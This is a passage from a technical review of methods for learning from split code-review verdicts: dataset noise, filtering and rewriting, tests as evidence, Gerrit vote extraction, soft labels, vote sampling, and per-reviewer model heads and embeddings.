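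The NUTMEG model gives each item one true label per group. An annotator either reports their group's label or ignores it when answering, and the model estimates how often each annotator ignores it. NUTMEG recovered both groups' opinions fairly well, and its estimates of annotators' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, against 0.58 for MACE, the model most similar to it. It was less accurate for the minority group, mainly because some items had too few minority labels to distinguish an opinion from a random answer.

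This test favoured NUTMEG, since the simulated annotators behaved as the method assumes people do. NUTMEG also requires each annotator's group as an input. A software project might group reviewers by team, or separate maintainers from occasional contributors, but nobody knows whether reviewers' real differences match those groups. Ivey and colleagues suggest that researchers could also infer groups from behaviour. That would require long histories of reviews of similar code, and the operations engineer might be the only member of their group.

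### Noise in the review datasets

Studies of code review data have mostly looked for a different kind of noise, comments that make poor training examples. In *Code Review Automation*, Tufano, Dabić and colleagues (2024) inspected 2,291 predictions that three review systems had made on their test sets, all for Java code. They discarded 574 of the examples, or 25 per cent, as faulty. In 281 of these, a human couldn't tell what the reviewer wanted, often because the earlier conversation was missing. For example, "Ah, ok, that would be clearer" can't be understood without the message it answers. In another 182, the reviewer requested no change, and in 74 the author had changed the code but not in response to the comment.

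Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, found a higher rate in the CodeReviewer training set. They labelled a comment "valid" if it clearly asked for an improvement to the code and "noisy" otherwise, and judged 98 of 270 comments (36 per cent) to be noisy. One noisy comment was "Why do we have this flag?" The distinction was not obvious to the labellers, two of whom reached a kappa of only 0.57 on the first 50 comments. Their kappa rose to 0.83 after they discussed their differences.

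The highest estimate comes from Centellas-Claros, Pakarati-Cofre and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training Data for Generating Code Review Comments*. They judged 184 of 383 pairs from the same training set (48 per cent) to be misaligned, meaning that a model that saw only the diff could not be expected to produce the comment. In 98 of these pairs the comment proposed no action, and more than half of those comments were questions. In 61 the comment depended on something outside the diff, and in 25 its meaning was unclear.

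The three rates differ partly because the researchers asked different questions, and none of the rates is an estimate of how often reviewers are wrong. A question about a flag may be the most useful comment in a review, since it may lead the author to discover that the flag does nothing. A reviewer who refers to code elsewhere in the file may know more than one who has read only the diff. Centellas-Claros and colleagues argue that such comments are legitimate parts of a review but don't suit the task of generating comments from a diff. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a comment can meet their definition of "valid" and still be technically incorrect, because checking it would have required knowledge of the project. Their filter can therefore keep a confident demand for the wrong fix while removing a good question.

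### Filtering and rewriting

Liu and colleagues used language models to remove noisy comments. Of the comments GPT-3.5 kept, 85 per cent were valid, compared with 64 per cent of the unfiltered sample, but it discarded nearly two thirds of the valid comments. The researchers then trained the CodeReviewer model on the roughly 40,000 examples that remained of the full 118,000. On test comments that people had labelled valid, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with the human wording, rose from 6.17 to 6.97. Training on a random sample of the same size gave 6.20, so the improvement came from the choice of comments. Human raters also found the retrained model's comments more informative, at 4.27 out of 5 against 3.44. Part of that gain is due to the rating scale, which gave low marks to requests for clarification, the kind of comment the filter had removed.

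Centellas-Claros and colleagues repeated the filtering with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini on their own 383 pairs, 52 per cent of which were suitable. The best combination of model and instructions kept 60 per cent of the suitable pairs, and 71 per cent of the pairs it kept were suitable. Adding the researchers' categories to the instructions didn't help much. GPT-4o-mini rejected most of the pairs, and in one set-up accepted only 29. Current models would probably do better, but they still couldn't judge a reply to a conversation that the dataset leaves out.

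Reviewers often express doubt as a question, and they often answer one another in short remarks that make no sense alone. A filter that removes both kinds of comment will make reviewers seem to agree more than they did, which is a particular problem for a study of disagreement.

Rewriting can do the same in a less visible way. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) instructed Llama 3.1 to make the CodeReviewer comments clearer, shorter and more polite without changing their meaning. The share that prescribed an action rose from 62.6 to 90.2 per cent, which is hard to explain by better wording alone. In one example, a reviewer who was unsure which of two values should mark an invalid ID had asked about it, with some swearing. The rewritten comment recommends one of the values, citing standard conventions, although the reviewer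 had recommended neither.

A model trained on the rewritten comments reached a BLEU score of 11.26, against 7.71 for one trained on the originals. But each model was tested on reproducing its own version of the comments, and uniform comments are easier to predict. In a later paper, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) acknowledge that rewriting everything had made the comments too uniform. Their new method leaves good comments alone and uses them as examples for rewriting the poor ones. This restores variety of vocabulary and style, but they did not measure variety of judgement, which could still shrink if most of the hesitant comments are among the poor ones.

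### What tests can settle

A test is better evidence than a vote when reviewers disagree about what the code does. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned review comments into tests to check whether AI reviewers notice the same problems as people. A language model wrote each test, and they kept it only if it failed on the code under review and passed on the version that addressed the comment. One reviewer of a Telegram bot library noticed that a function would crash on a malformed keyboard layout instead of reporting it as invalid. The test calls the function with such a layout and checks the result. If another reviewer had approved that code, the test would show that the approval was an oversight, provided everyone agreed on what the function should do.

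Few comments led to tests of this kind. Zhang and colleagues started with 1,313 comments and finished with 234 tests. Only 42 of the tests, about 3 for every 100 original comments, ran the code and checked its behaviour. The other 192 checked the source for a particular name or pattern. The final step removed tests that a coding agent could not pass when given the reviewer's comment, so these numbers understate how many comments were testable. Even so, most of what these reviewers asked for was about how the code was written.

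A test that inspects the source code can treat one reviewer's preference as the only right answer. In another project, a database field allowed 200 characters, and a reviewer asked for a different field type, TextField, so that users wouldn't run out of space. Claude Code, an AI tool, noticed the same limit but suggested raising it to match a similar field, or documenting it. The test passes only if the source code contains TextField. Zhang and colleagues consider TextField the proper fix, and they may be right, but the test can't show that it is better than a higher limit, because it only checks whether the author did what the reviewer asked.

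Tests also can't settle disagreements about thresholds. A benchmark can show that a query takes 40 milliseconds, but somebody still has to decide how long a wait is acceptable.

### Later revisions, written rules and merges

If the author changes the code in the next revision, the objector may have been right, but the change doesn't prove it. The change may have nothing to do with the objection. Among 964 examples in which a revision was supposed to implement a comment, Tufano and colleagues found 74 unrelated changes, or about 8 per cent. An author may also comply with a bad suggestion just to get the change merged.

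Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives an example of why a change to the line a reviewer commented on doesn't prove that the problem was fixed. A function should reject every quantity that isn't positive, but a reviewer notices that it accepts -3. The first revision only reformats the line. The second rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. The third fixes the problem completely, and the fourth makes the function accept zero again by changing a helper function elsewhere.

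Alenezi tested that rule on artificial revision histories containing 441 review concerns. In 72.9 per cent of the assessments where a problem was still present, the rule marked it as resolved. Checks written from the review comments, and rerun whenever relevant code changed, reduced this to 13 per cent. The histories consisted of small programs built to include partial repairs and recurring faults, so 72.9 per cent isn't an estimate for real projects. Later events that bear on the original objection would be better evidence, such as a bug report describing the crash that one reviewer predicted. Such a report can reveal an oversight, but its absence proves little, because users may never have triggered the fault.

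A written rule can settle a conflict when one reviewer doesn't know the project's policy. In Pereira and colleagues' annotated comment about old versions of Python, for example, a list of supported versions would show whether the warning mattered. The rule has to be the one in force at the time of the review. Many conventions, though, have never been written down. Zhang and colleagues describe a reviewer on the Lightning AI project who asked an author to read a setting the same way the existing code did. Maintainers would find that obvious, but the diff wouldn't show it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that projects record such conventions in style guides or in instruction files for AI agents. A written rule doesn't prove that the convention is wise, however, and two reviewers who know it may still disagree about whether to allow an exception.

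Whether a change merged is the easiest outcome to collect and usually the least informative. It shows what the project decided, which is enough for a model meant to predict decisions. But a change can merge with an unnoticed defect, or because the only objector is on holiday. A sound change can fail to merge because its author stopped replying or a colleague had already fixed the problem. A reviewer may also sensibly object to merging a change before a release, and the change may then merge unaltered afterwards. Treating that merge as proof that the reviewer was wrong would teach a model that the objection was a mistake.

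### Whether to settle on one label

Averaging makes most sense when reviewers are looking for defects. Random mistakes tend to cancel out when enough people vote, and the project has to decide whether to merge the change anyway. Oversights are common, and few changes have enough reviewers to show whether a lone dissenter holds a considered view or made a mistake. A researcher who preserves every disagreement in the training data therefore risks teaching a model to treat a missed crash as a real difference of judgement.

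Oversights more often lead reviewers to approve a defective change than to object to a sound one. Suppose that each of five reviewers independently notices a kind of defect 40 per cent of the time. At least one reviewer will notice it in 92 per cent of cases, but three or more will notice it in only 32 per cent. A majority vote would then label two thirds of the defective changes as sound, and adding more reviewers would increase that share.

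This is a good reason to avoid majority vote, but it doesn't rule out a single label. If those five reviewers objected to only 1 per cent of sound changes, and 30 per cent of changes were defective, one objection and four approvals would imply a 70 per cent chance of a defect. A Dawid-Skene model could estimate that probability if the reviewers had judged enough of the same changes. Where the question has a factual answer, weighting verdicts by each reviewer's reliability seems clearly better than counting them equally or preserving them as opinions.

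The case for preserving disagreement is strongest where competent people would still disagree after seeing all the evidence. Tufano and colleagues describe a change that raised a log message from the "trace" level to the more visible "info" level. The human reviewer objected and ChatGPT approved, so the researchers counted ChatGPT's answer as a failure. Yet the earlier dispute over a quieter log message shows that reasonable reviewers can want such messages to be visible. The AI reviewers that Zhang and colleagues tested led to fixes for only 20 to 32 per cent of the problems that people had raised, but two annotators judged 77 of the 92 AI comments they examined to be useful. Evidently, many comments that don't match a human reviewer's are not mistakes.

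Averaging also can't be undone, whereas a researcher who keeps the individual verdicts can compute a majority at any time.

That is a strong argument for storing every verdict, but a much weaker one for training on all of them equally. A reviewer who accidentally approved a change that causes a crash wasn't expressing a different judgement, and would probably be glad to have the verdict corrected. Yung and colleagues warn that ambiguity can blur the line between error and interpretation, so even careful readers won't be able to sort some cases. But many conflicts combine a factual question that somebody can check with a question of judgement. In the dispute over the quieter log, a test can show whether users see the message under the default settings, but the reviewers can accept the result and still disagree about whether users ought to see it.

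## Training on split verdicts with soft labels

Reviewers who agree on what a change does may still disagree about whether to accept it. A soft label includes that disagreement in the training target. If one reviewer in three objects, the model learns to predict a one-third chance of an objection. The calculation is simple, but a researcher first has to decide which entries in a review record count as votes. Few changes have enough votes to estimate the split reliably. Most tests of soft labels have also used images or ordinary text, not code reviews.

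### From a review record to a target

Suppose a change in Gerrit has two revisions. Reviewer C gives the first a -1, and the author rewrites part of the code. On the second revision, reviewer A gives a +2, reviewer B gives a +1, and C gives another -1, then raises it to +1 after a discussion. The revision also passes an automated test. The author invites a fourth reviewer, D, who never responds.

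The target should describe a single revision, so C's objection to the first one doesn't count. According to Gerrit's documentation, Gerrit by default copies review scores to a new revision when the author has only moved the same edits onto a newer version of the code base, and projects can allow more copying. A -2 also stays in force on later revisions until the reviewer withdraws it. A researcher should count these scores only on the revision where the reviewer gave them. GitHub's *Approving a pull request with required reviews* describes a setting that dismisses approvals when the author pushes new code, so the final state of a pull request may not show them.

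Treating every reviewed revision of a change as a separate example keeps the splits that appear in later revisions. Using only the first revision would be simpler but would lose those splits. Hirao and colleagues found that three quarters of split scores had appeared by the third revision in Qt and by the fourth in OpenStack. When every revision is included, all revisions of one change must go into the same part of the data, because otherwise the test set will contain code nearly identical to the training code.

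Only other people's votes should count, so the author's own score and the automated test's vote are excluded. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) explains that tests and other tools usually vote on separate Gerrit labels such as "Verified", which makes them easy to leave out. GitHub lists approvals by Copilot, its AI reviewer, alongside human ones, so researchers have to filter by account. For C, Hirao and colleagues' rule keeps the first score on the revision, the -1. A researcher who wants to predict where a discussion will end, rather than reviewers' initial opinions, should use the last score instead.

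The researcher then has to map the scores to classes. Gerrit's documentation describes a +2 as basically a +1 from somebody with the final say, so both can become "approve". A -1 and a -2 can both become "object". A 0 means that the reviewer has no informed opinion, so the researcher should drop it. This mapping loses some information. A reviewer who gives a -1 may be willing to live with the change if somebody else accepts it, so "object" doesn't always mean "reject". Projects can also change how the scores count. The project in *Code Review as Decision-Making* adds up everyone's scores and requires a total of +2, so two +1 scores can have the effect of a single +2.

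The second revision now has two approvals and one objection. Dividing each count by the number of votes gives a soft label of two thirds for "approve" and one third for "object".

### Missing, influenced and self-selected votes

D's silence could mean agreement, lack of time or lack of interest. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (Ruangwan, Thongtanunam and colleagues, 2018) studied 230,090 changes in Android, LibreOffice, OpenStack and Qt. Depending on the project, 16 to 66 per cent of changes had at least one invited reviewer who gave neither a score nor a comment. Counting D as an approval would lower the share of objections from 33 to 25 per cent, with no evidence that D approved.

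Leaving D out is better, but it assumes that silent reviewers would have voted like the others. Ruangwan and colleagues found that a reviewer's past response rate and experience of writing the affected code were strongly associated with whether they took part, so the missing votes are not a random sample. A researcher could use these predictors to give more weight to voters who resemble the silent reviewers. This wouldn't help with lazy consensus, where reviewers stay silent because somebody else has already raised their objection.

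Votes may also influence one another. Thongtanunam and Hassan (2021), in *Review Dynamics and Their Impact on Software Quality*, examined 83,750 changes in OpenStack and Qt. Reviewers were more likely to approve a change when a larger share of the earlier votes was positive. When presenting the study, they quoted an OpenStack reviewer who gave a +2 partly because a colleague had already given a +1. Some of the association probably arises because everyone approves good code. The researchers controlled for measurable features such as the size of the change, but these can't fully capture its quality.

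*Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020) found less influence on what reviewers notice. In its experiment, 85 developers reviewed code, some of them with an earlier reviewer's comment about a bug in view. The comment made a difference for only one of the four bugs tested. Developers who had read about a missing null check were more likely to find another one. This is reassuring about bug-finding, but the experiment did not measure whether people defer to a colleague's verdict.

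If B approved the second revision only because A had, the record contains two independent opinions, evenly split. Using just the first vote on each revision would remove this influence, but also nearly all the evidence of disagreement. Another option is to give the model the earlier votes as input and train it to predict the next one.

Reviewers also choose which changes to review, and *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* describes open-source reviewers as experts who concentrate on changes in their own area. The one-third share therefore estimates how these experts would vote, which is the right quantity for predicting their verdicts.

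### The loss on a two-to-one split

With two classes, the cross-entropy against a soft label becomes:

L = −[s log q + (1 − s) log(1 − q)]

Here s is the share of reviewers who objected and q is the model's probability of an objection. If s is one third and q is 20 per cent, the loss is (1/3 × 1.609) + (2/3 × 0.223), or 0.685. Against the majority label, "approve", the same q gives a loss of only 0.223. The soft loss is lowest, at 0.637, when q is one third.

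The soft loss can't reach zero on a split vote. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, give the standard identity that explains this:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy of the votes, measures how divided they are, and here it is 0.637. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the prediction is from the votes and accounts for the remaining 0.05 or so of the loss. A model can therefore have a high loss on contested changes even when it predicts the votes perfectly. Researchers can use the divergence to find where a model predicts badly.

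Singh and colleagues compared soft and majority labels on photographs, pairs of sentences judged for logical relation, and texts rated for politeness. Soft labels reduced the divergence between the model's predictions and human votes by 32 per cent on the photographs, 13 per cent on the sentence pairs and 16 per cent on the politeness texts. The paper gives an average reduction of 32 per cent, but these three figures average about 20. Accuracy rose only on the sentence pairs, from 51.8 to 55.3 per cent. The main benefit was more realistic probabilities, which appeared even on the politeness texts, where each text had an average of 6.7 annotators.

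Soft labels seem to help most on ambiguous items. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) reports that soft labels added 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points of accuracy on ambiguous handwritten digits, beyond the gain from correcting the labels. The benefit was smaller on ordinary digits.

The results are less encouraging when votes are few and classes are many. In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno (2026) trained models to recognise 28 emotions in Reddit comments, each labelled by three to five annotators. They measured how far the models' predictions were from the annotators' votes using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Three standard models were slightly further from the votes when trained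 on soft labels (0.528 to 0.538) than on majority labels (0.516 to 0.524). The researchers' own method, which averages many sampled versions of the model's final layer, gave almost the same result with both kinds of label. One possible reason is that a handful of votes spread over 28 emotions gives very crude shares, both for training and for scoring. Approve-or-object verdicts have only two classes, but they often have even fewer votes.

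### When there are only one or two votes

*A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) reports that changes in open-source projects get one or two reviewers on average. Suppose 20 per cent of all qualified reviewers would object to a change. If two of them are chosen at random to review it, they will disagree 32 per cent of the time. The recorded share of objections can only be 0, 50 or 100 per cent, so it will never match the true 20 per cent.

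A *prior* can make these estimates less extreme. It adds imaginary votes that represent what is normal for the project before anyone reviews the change. With a prior equivalent to one objection and four approvals, the target becomes:

s = (objections + 1) / (votes + 5)

| Verdicts | How often | Recorded share of objections | Share with the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both approve | 64% | 0% | 14% |
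| One approves, one objects | 32% | 50% | 29% |
| Both object | 4% | 100% | 43% |

For this change, the prior cuts the target's root-mean-square error from 28 to 8 percentage points. Its influence shrinks as real votes accumulate, so a five-to-five split would give a target of 40 per cent, much closer to the recorded 50 per cent.

With few votes, the prior can badly understate disagreement. If half of all qualified reviewers would object to a change, the target computed from two votes averages 29 per cent. Even if both reviewers object, the target is only 43 per cent, which still favours approval. A researcher can set the prior's average from the project's usual rate of objections, and choose its strength by testing which value best predicts held-out votes. Separate priors for different kinds of change might also help if, for example, changes to a public interface usually attract more objections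 than bug fixes.

Crude shares do less harm in training than you might expect from the table, because they still average 20 per cent. A model that sees many similar changes can therefore learn the right probability even though every target is wrong. It will do worse if it memorises the individual targets. A crude share is also misleading when used to decide whether a particular change is contested.

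Whether soft labels differ on average from majority-vote labels depends on the number of reviewers and how the researcher breaks ties. With one reviewer, the two are identical. With two reviewers, they have the same average if the researcher breaks ties at random. With three, a majority would object to the example change only 10 per cent of the time, so a model trained on majority labels would learn 10 per cent instead of 20. Soft labels therefore have little advantage in a project where most changes have one or two reviewers, unless the researcher breaks every tie in favour of approval.

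### Training on one vote at a time

A researcher can also keep the individual votes and train on one at a time. *Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) compares this approach with soft labels on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs that people sorted into ten categories, with about 50 votes per image. At the start of each epoch, or pass through the training data, the sampling method draws one vote at random for each image and uses it as a hard label.

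They proved that sampling has the same expected loss as soft labels. In the code review example, sampling picks the objection a third of the time, and a model that predicts 20 per cent then has a loss of 1.609. It picks an approval two thirds of the time, and the loss is then 0.223. The average is 0.685, the same as the soft-label loss. In general, if y is the sampled vote:

E[−log q(y)] = −Σ p(c) log q(c) = H(p, q)

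The average gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model, is also the same. For the model's raw score for "object", the gradient is the predicted probability minus the target. With the soft label, this is 0.20 − 0.33, or about −0.13. With sampling, it is −0.80 a third of the time and +0.20 the rest of the time, which averages about −0.13. Sampling adds noise to the individual steps, with the most noise where annotators disagree most and none where they are unanimous.

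Gheibi and Ghazizadeh trained a standard image network, ResNet-18, on 80 per cent of the images and tested it on the rest. To imitate smaller datasets, they drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes from each image's full set. They also tested *multipass*, which shuffles each image's votes once and then uses them in turn, and they repeated this test with a different shuffle. The table gives the average soft cross-entropy on test images over five runs, where lower is better.

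| Training method | 5 votes | 10 votes | 25 votes | 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| Sampling one vote per epoch | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.529 |
| Multipass | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.524 |
| Multipass, different shuffle | 0.556 | 0.539 | 0.508 | 0.523 |

Training on single votes did better than training on soft labels in all 12 comparisons, by 0.02 to 0.04, and in nine of them it did better in all five runs. None of the differences is statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but five runs were too few to reach significance, however consistent the results. Soft labels did worse with 50 votes than with 25, so chance could account for differences of this size. The gains from single votes were larger for images whose few sampled votes were, by chance, unrepresentative. Perhaps training on a different vote each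 time makes it harder for a network to memorise a misleading vote share.

With all the votes available, the advantage disappeared. Sampling had a loss of 0.505 and soft labels 0.510, both far below majority vote's 0.728. Majority vote also had nearly four times the calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right.

These results are for photographs, and even five votes are more than most changes receive. In Hirao and colleagues' data, changes with several reviewers and no split averaged about four reviewers in the OpenStack projects and just over two in the Qt projects. With one vote, sampling and soft labels are the same method, and with two they differ only when the reviewers disagree. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh's simulated votes were also independent random draws, which reviewers' votes are not.

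In another of their tests, which is closer to code review, they kept each sampled label for 50 epochs before drawing a new one, and the loss rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A change with one reviewer keeps the same label throughout training, so a network has even more opportunity to memorise it.

### Getting more from each annotator

When there are few annotators, asking how confident they are provides more information. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this on tweets about COVID-19 vaccines (one to three annotators each) and reports debunking COVID-19 disinformation (one to six). The method gives each annotator's chosen class a probability equal to their stated confidence, divides the rest among the other classes, and averages the probabilities across annotators. If one code reviewer approved with 90 per cent confidence and another objected with 60 per cent,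 the share of objections would be (0.10 + 0.60) / 2, or 35 per cent, compared with 50 per cent from a simple count.

The table gives calibration error and F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. Lower error and higher F1 are better. The soft labels without confidence always gave 70 per cent to each annotator's chosen class.

| Training target | Tweets: F1 | Tweets: calibration error | Reports: F1 | Reports: calibration error |
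|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 70.2 | 0.237 | 67.1 | 0.211 |
| Soft labels without confidence | 71.0 | 0.171 | 68.2 | 0.160 |
| Hard labels weighted by confidence | 73.1 | 0.198 | 69.0 | 0.190 |
| Soft labels with confidence | 73.7 | 0.107 | 71.1 | 0.096 |

On the tweets, most of the gain in F1 came from using confidence, and soft labels added little. Using both together improved calibration the most. But on the reports, hard labels with *label smoothing*, which moves a small fixed amount of probability to the other classes whether or not the annotators disagreed, also reached 0.096. Some of the improvement in calibration may therefore come simply from making the targets less extreme. The test sets consisted of texts with confident labels, nearly all of which the annotators had agreed on, so the experiment shows that soft labels can improve performance on clear cases but not how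 well the model predicts a split.

People differ in what they mean by "90 per cent sure", so Wu and colleagues also adjusted each annotator's confidence according to how often others agreed with them. With second-choice labels included, this adjustment raised F1 on the tweets from 74.5 to 75.2. It lowered F1 on the reports from 71.1 to 70.4, probably because too few annotators had labelled the same items. Code review data would often have the same problem. Gerrit's scores also don't record confidence, since a +1 and a +2 differ only in the permission they require. A project could ask its reviewers how sure they are, or a researcher could look for phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" in their comments.

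*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (Pastor and Oostdijk, 2026) reports a larger gain on difficult cases. At least three annotators labelled each of 1,482 political tweets for whether it contained an enthymeme, an argument that leaves a premise or conclusion unstated. With soft labels instead of majority votes, the model's recall, the share of tweets containing enthymemes that it found, rose from 0.608 to 0.706.

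This is weak evidence for soft labels. The test set had only 149 tweets, and the two figures correspond to finding 31 and 36 of 51 implicit arguments, a difference of five tweets. In cross-validation on the other 1,333 tweets, recall fell from 0.671 to 0.648, although precision improved. Pastor and Oostdijk changed the loss function along with the labels, and they call the results preliminary.

Their soft labels came from the Dawid-Skene model, so a value of 0.6 is the estimated chance that a label is correct, not the share of annotators who chose it.

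Pastor and Oostdijk also found that agreement depended heavily on who did the labelling. Groups of three used the same guidelines, but agreement within a group ranged from 0.22 to 0.75 on a chance-corrected scale similar to kappa. The share of reviewers who object to a change may depend just as much on which three reviewed it.

### Scores that have an order

Keeping all four Gerrit scores preserves the difference between a mild objection and a block, but cross-entropy doesn't account for the order of the scores. Suppose every reviewer gives a change +2. One model predicts a 60 per cent chance of +2 and a 40 per cent chance of +1, while another predicts a 60 per cent chance of +2 and a 40 per cent chance of -2. Both predictions have a cross-entropy of 0.51, although the second is clearly worse. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has the same limitation.

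The *earth mover's distance* takes order into account. It measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other:

D(p, q) = Σ |P(k) − Q(k)|

P(k) and Q(k) are the observed and predicted probabilities of a score of k or lower. If neighbouring scores are one step apart, the model that predicted some +1 scores has a distance of 0.4, and the one that predicted some -2 scores has a distance of 1.2. The *ranked probability score* squares the differences before adding them, which gives 0.16 and 0.48.

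The squared version of the earth mover's distance is the better choice for training when votes are few. Suppose each change has one reviewer, and 20 per cent of reviewers would object. The average unsquared distance is lowest when the model predicts no chance of an objection, which is the majority label, while the average squared score is lowest when the model predicts 20 per cent.

Either measure requires the researcher to decide how far apart the scores are, and Gerrit's scores aren't evenly spaced. The difference between +1 and +2 mostly reflects the reviewer's permissions. A reviewer who can't give a -2 may use a -1 for a change they strongly oppose, while a -2 shortly before a release may concern only timing. Merging +1 and +2 leaves three classes (approve, object and block) whose order is easier to defend. If the researcher can't reliably tell objections from blocks in the data, two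 classes are safer, and order no longer matters.

### Why comments are harder to represent

Soft labels need a fixed set of mutually exclusive answers. Approving and objecting meet this condition, but review comments usually don't. If one reviewer asks for the log message to stay visible and another asks for a test, the two haven't disagreed, and the author can do both. Giving each comment a probability of one half would wrongly treat them as competing answers.

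Two reviewers can also make the same point in different words, and a simple count would treat their comments as different answers. Training a language model on each comment separately teaches it, on average, the mixture of comments that reviewers wrote, just as sampling votes teaches a classifier the vote shares. But the model then spreads its probability for any one point over all the ways of phrasing it. A system that outputs only the most likely comment also presents just one reviewer's side.

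It would be easier to turn the comments into separate yes-or-no questions, such as whether a reviewer objects to hiding the log message. Each question could then have its own soft label, though the researcher would still have to decide how to interpret reviews that don't mention the message.

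## Modelling each reviewer separately

A soft label shows that one of two reviewers objected, but not which one. If the objector was an operations engineer who objects to every hidden log message, a model trained on verdicts labelled by reviewer could have learned this habit and predicted the objection. Such models exist for labelled text. Some give each annotator a separate output, some learn a vector for each annotator, and others put a person's past judgements into a language model's prompt. No published system appears to do this with code review verdicts, so most of the evidence comes from language annotation. The closest test on code concerns judgements of readability.

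### A shared encoder with one head per reviewer

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, describe a design that later papers often use for comparison. A network called an *encoder* turns each text into a list of numbers, 768 of them in their experiments. All annotators share the encoder, but each has a *head*, a small output layer that turns those numbers into probabilities for that annotator's label:

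q_j(c | x) = softmax(W_j h(x) + b_j)

Here h(x) is the encoder's output for item x, and W_j and b_j are weights that belong to annotator j alone. The softmax function turns the raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss is the cross-entropy, summed over the labels that exist:

L = −Σ_i Σ_{j ∈ R(i)} log q_j(y_ij | x_i)

R(i) is the set of annotators who labelled item i, and y_ij is the label that annotator j gave it.

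In the quieter log message example, the project has five reviewers. Reviewer A approves the change, C objects, and the other three don't review it.

| Reviewer | Predicted chance of objecting | Verdict | Loss | Gradient for "object" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | Approve | 0.223 | +0.20 |
| B | 10% | None | – | – |
| C | 40% | Object | 0.916 | −0.60 |
| D | 35% | None | – | – |
| E | 15% | None | – | – |

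The total loss is 1.139. Training moves each raw score against its gradient, so A's score for "object" falls and C's rises three times as strongly. The loss contains no terms for B, D and E, so their heads don't change, and these reviewers' silence doesn't count as approval.

Their predictions can still change, because the same step also adjusts the shared encoder. If D has objected to the same kinds of change as C, their heads will have similar weights, and D's predicted chance of objecting will probably rise too. A head can therefore benefit from reviews that its reviewer took no part in. Unlike a soft-label loss, this loss can also approach zero on a split vote, because A's head and C's head can both be right.

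Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested the design on 27,665 social media posts that 18 annotators had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 and the time needed to train on 80 per cent of the data.

| Model | F1 on majority labels | F1 on individual labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority votes | 57.3 | – | 21 minutes |
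| A separate model for each annotator | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158 minutes |
| Shared encoder with one head each | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22 minutes |

The separate models did worse than the heads because each one learned only from its own annotator's labels. Sharing the encoder solved this problem and took almost no extra time. The researchers did not measure how well the majority-vote model predicted individual labels, so this experiment doesn't show that the heads predict them better.

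In a second dataset, 82 annotators labelled Reddit comments for six emotions. A model with a separate head for each annotator predicted the majority label better than the standard model for only two emotions. The annotators averaged more than 2,000 labels each, but 29 had fewer than 1,000 in the training data and six had fewer than 100. Few comments express any one emotion, so some heads had no positive examples to learn from. With only the 53 annotators who had more than 1,000 labels, the heads did better on four of the six emotions, though the results of different training runs still overlapped.

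The spread of the heads' predictions was also a better indicator of which posts had divided the annotators than the usual measures of a single model's confidence. But a model trained directly to predict the amount of disagreement did about as well. A team that only wants to know which changes its reviewers will disagree on may not need to model each reviewer separately.

### A vector for each reviewer

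With two classes and 768 inputs, a head has 1,538 weights, all of which it has to learn from one person's labels. An *annotator embedding* needs about half as many numbers per person, and everyone shares the same output layer. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (Mokhberian, Marmarelis and colleagues, 2023) adds the annotator's vector to the encoder's output before classification. Its loss penalises long vectors, which keeps predictions for people with few labels close to the common one. Another term in the loss pulls two annotators' vectors together when they give the same text the same label and pushes them apart when they disagree.

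The table compares three models by their F1 for each annotator, averaged over annotators.

| Dataset | Trained on majority votes | One head each | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 66.8 | 61.9 | 69.7 |
| Irony | 58.6 | 57.3 | 59.7 |
| Toxic tweets | 68.6 | 66.6 | 71.1 |

In averages that weighted each person equally, the heads predicted individuals' labels worse on all three datasets than the majority model, which does not distinguish between individuals. When all the labels were pooled, which gave prolific annotators more weight, the heads beat the majority model every time. Heads therefore seem to work well for prolific annotators but poorly for the rest.

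Adding a vector may capture less about a reviewer than one might hope. If the shared output layer is linear, with weights w, the score for "object" is:

w · (h(x) + v_j) = w · h(x) + w · v_j

The last term is the same for every change, so it can model reviewer j as stricter or more lenient than colleagues overall, but not as strict about logs and lenient about tests. A head can model that difference because it weights each part of the encoder's output separately.

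Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, avoid this limit by adding the vector at the network's input, where later layers can combine it with the text. They also tried a second kind of vector, which averages the embeddings of the labels a person has given to other items. A reviewer who had approved nine changes out of ten would get nine tenths of the "approve" vector plus one tenth of the "object" vector. A newcomer would have one after a single verdict, with no retraining. On four datasets with more than 50 annotators each, the vectors improved performance by between 4 and 17 per cent and added less than 1 per cent to the model's size. The experiment did not include any newcomers, because every annotator in the test data had also appeared in the training data.

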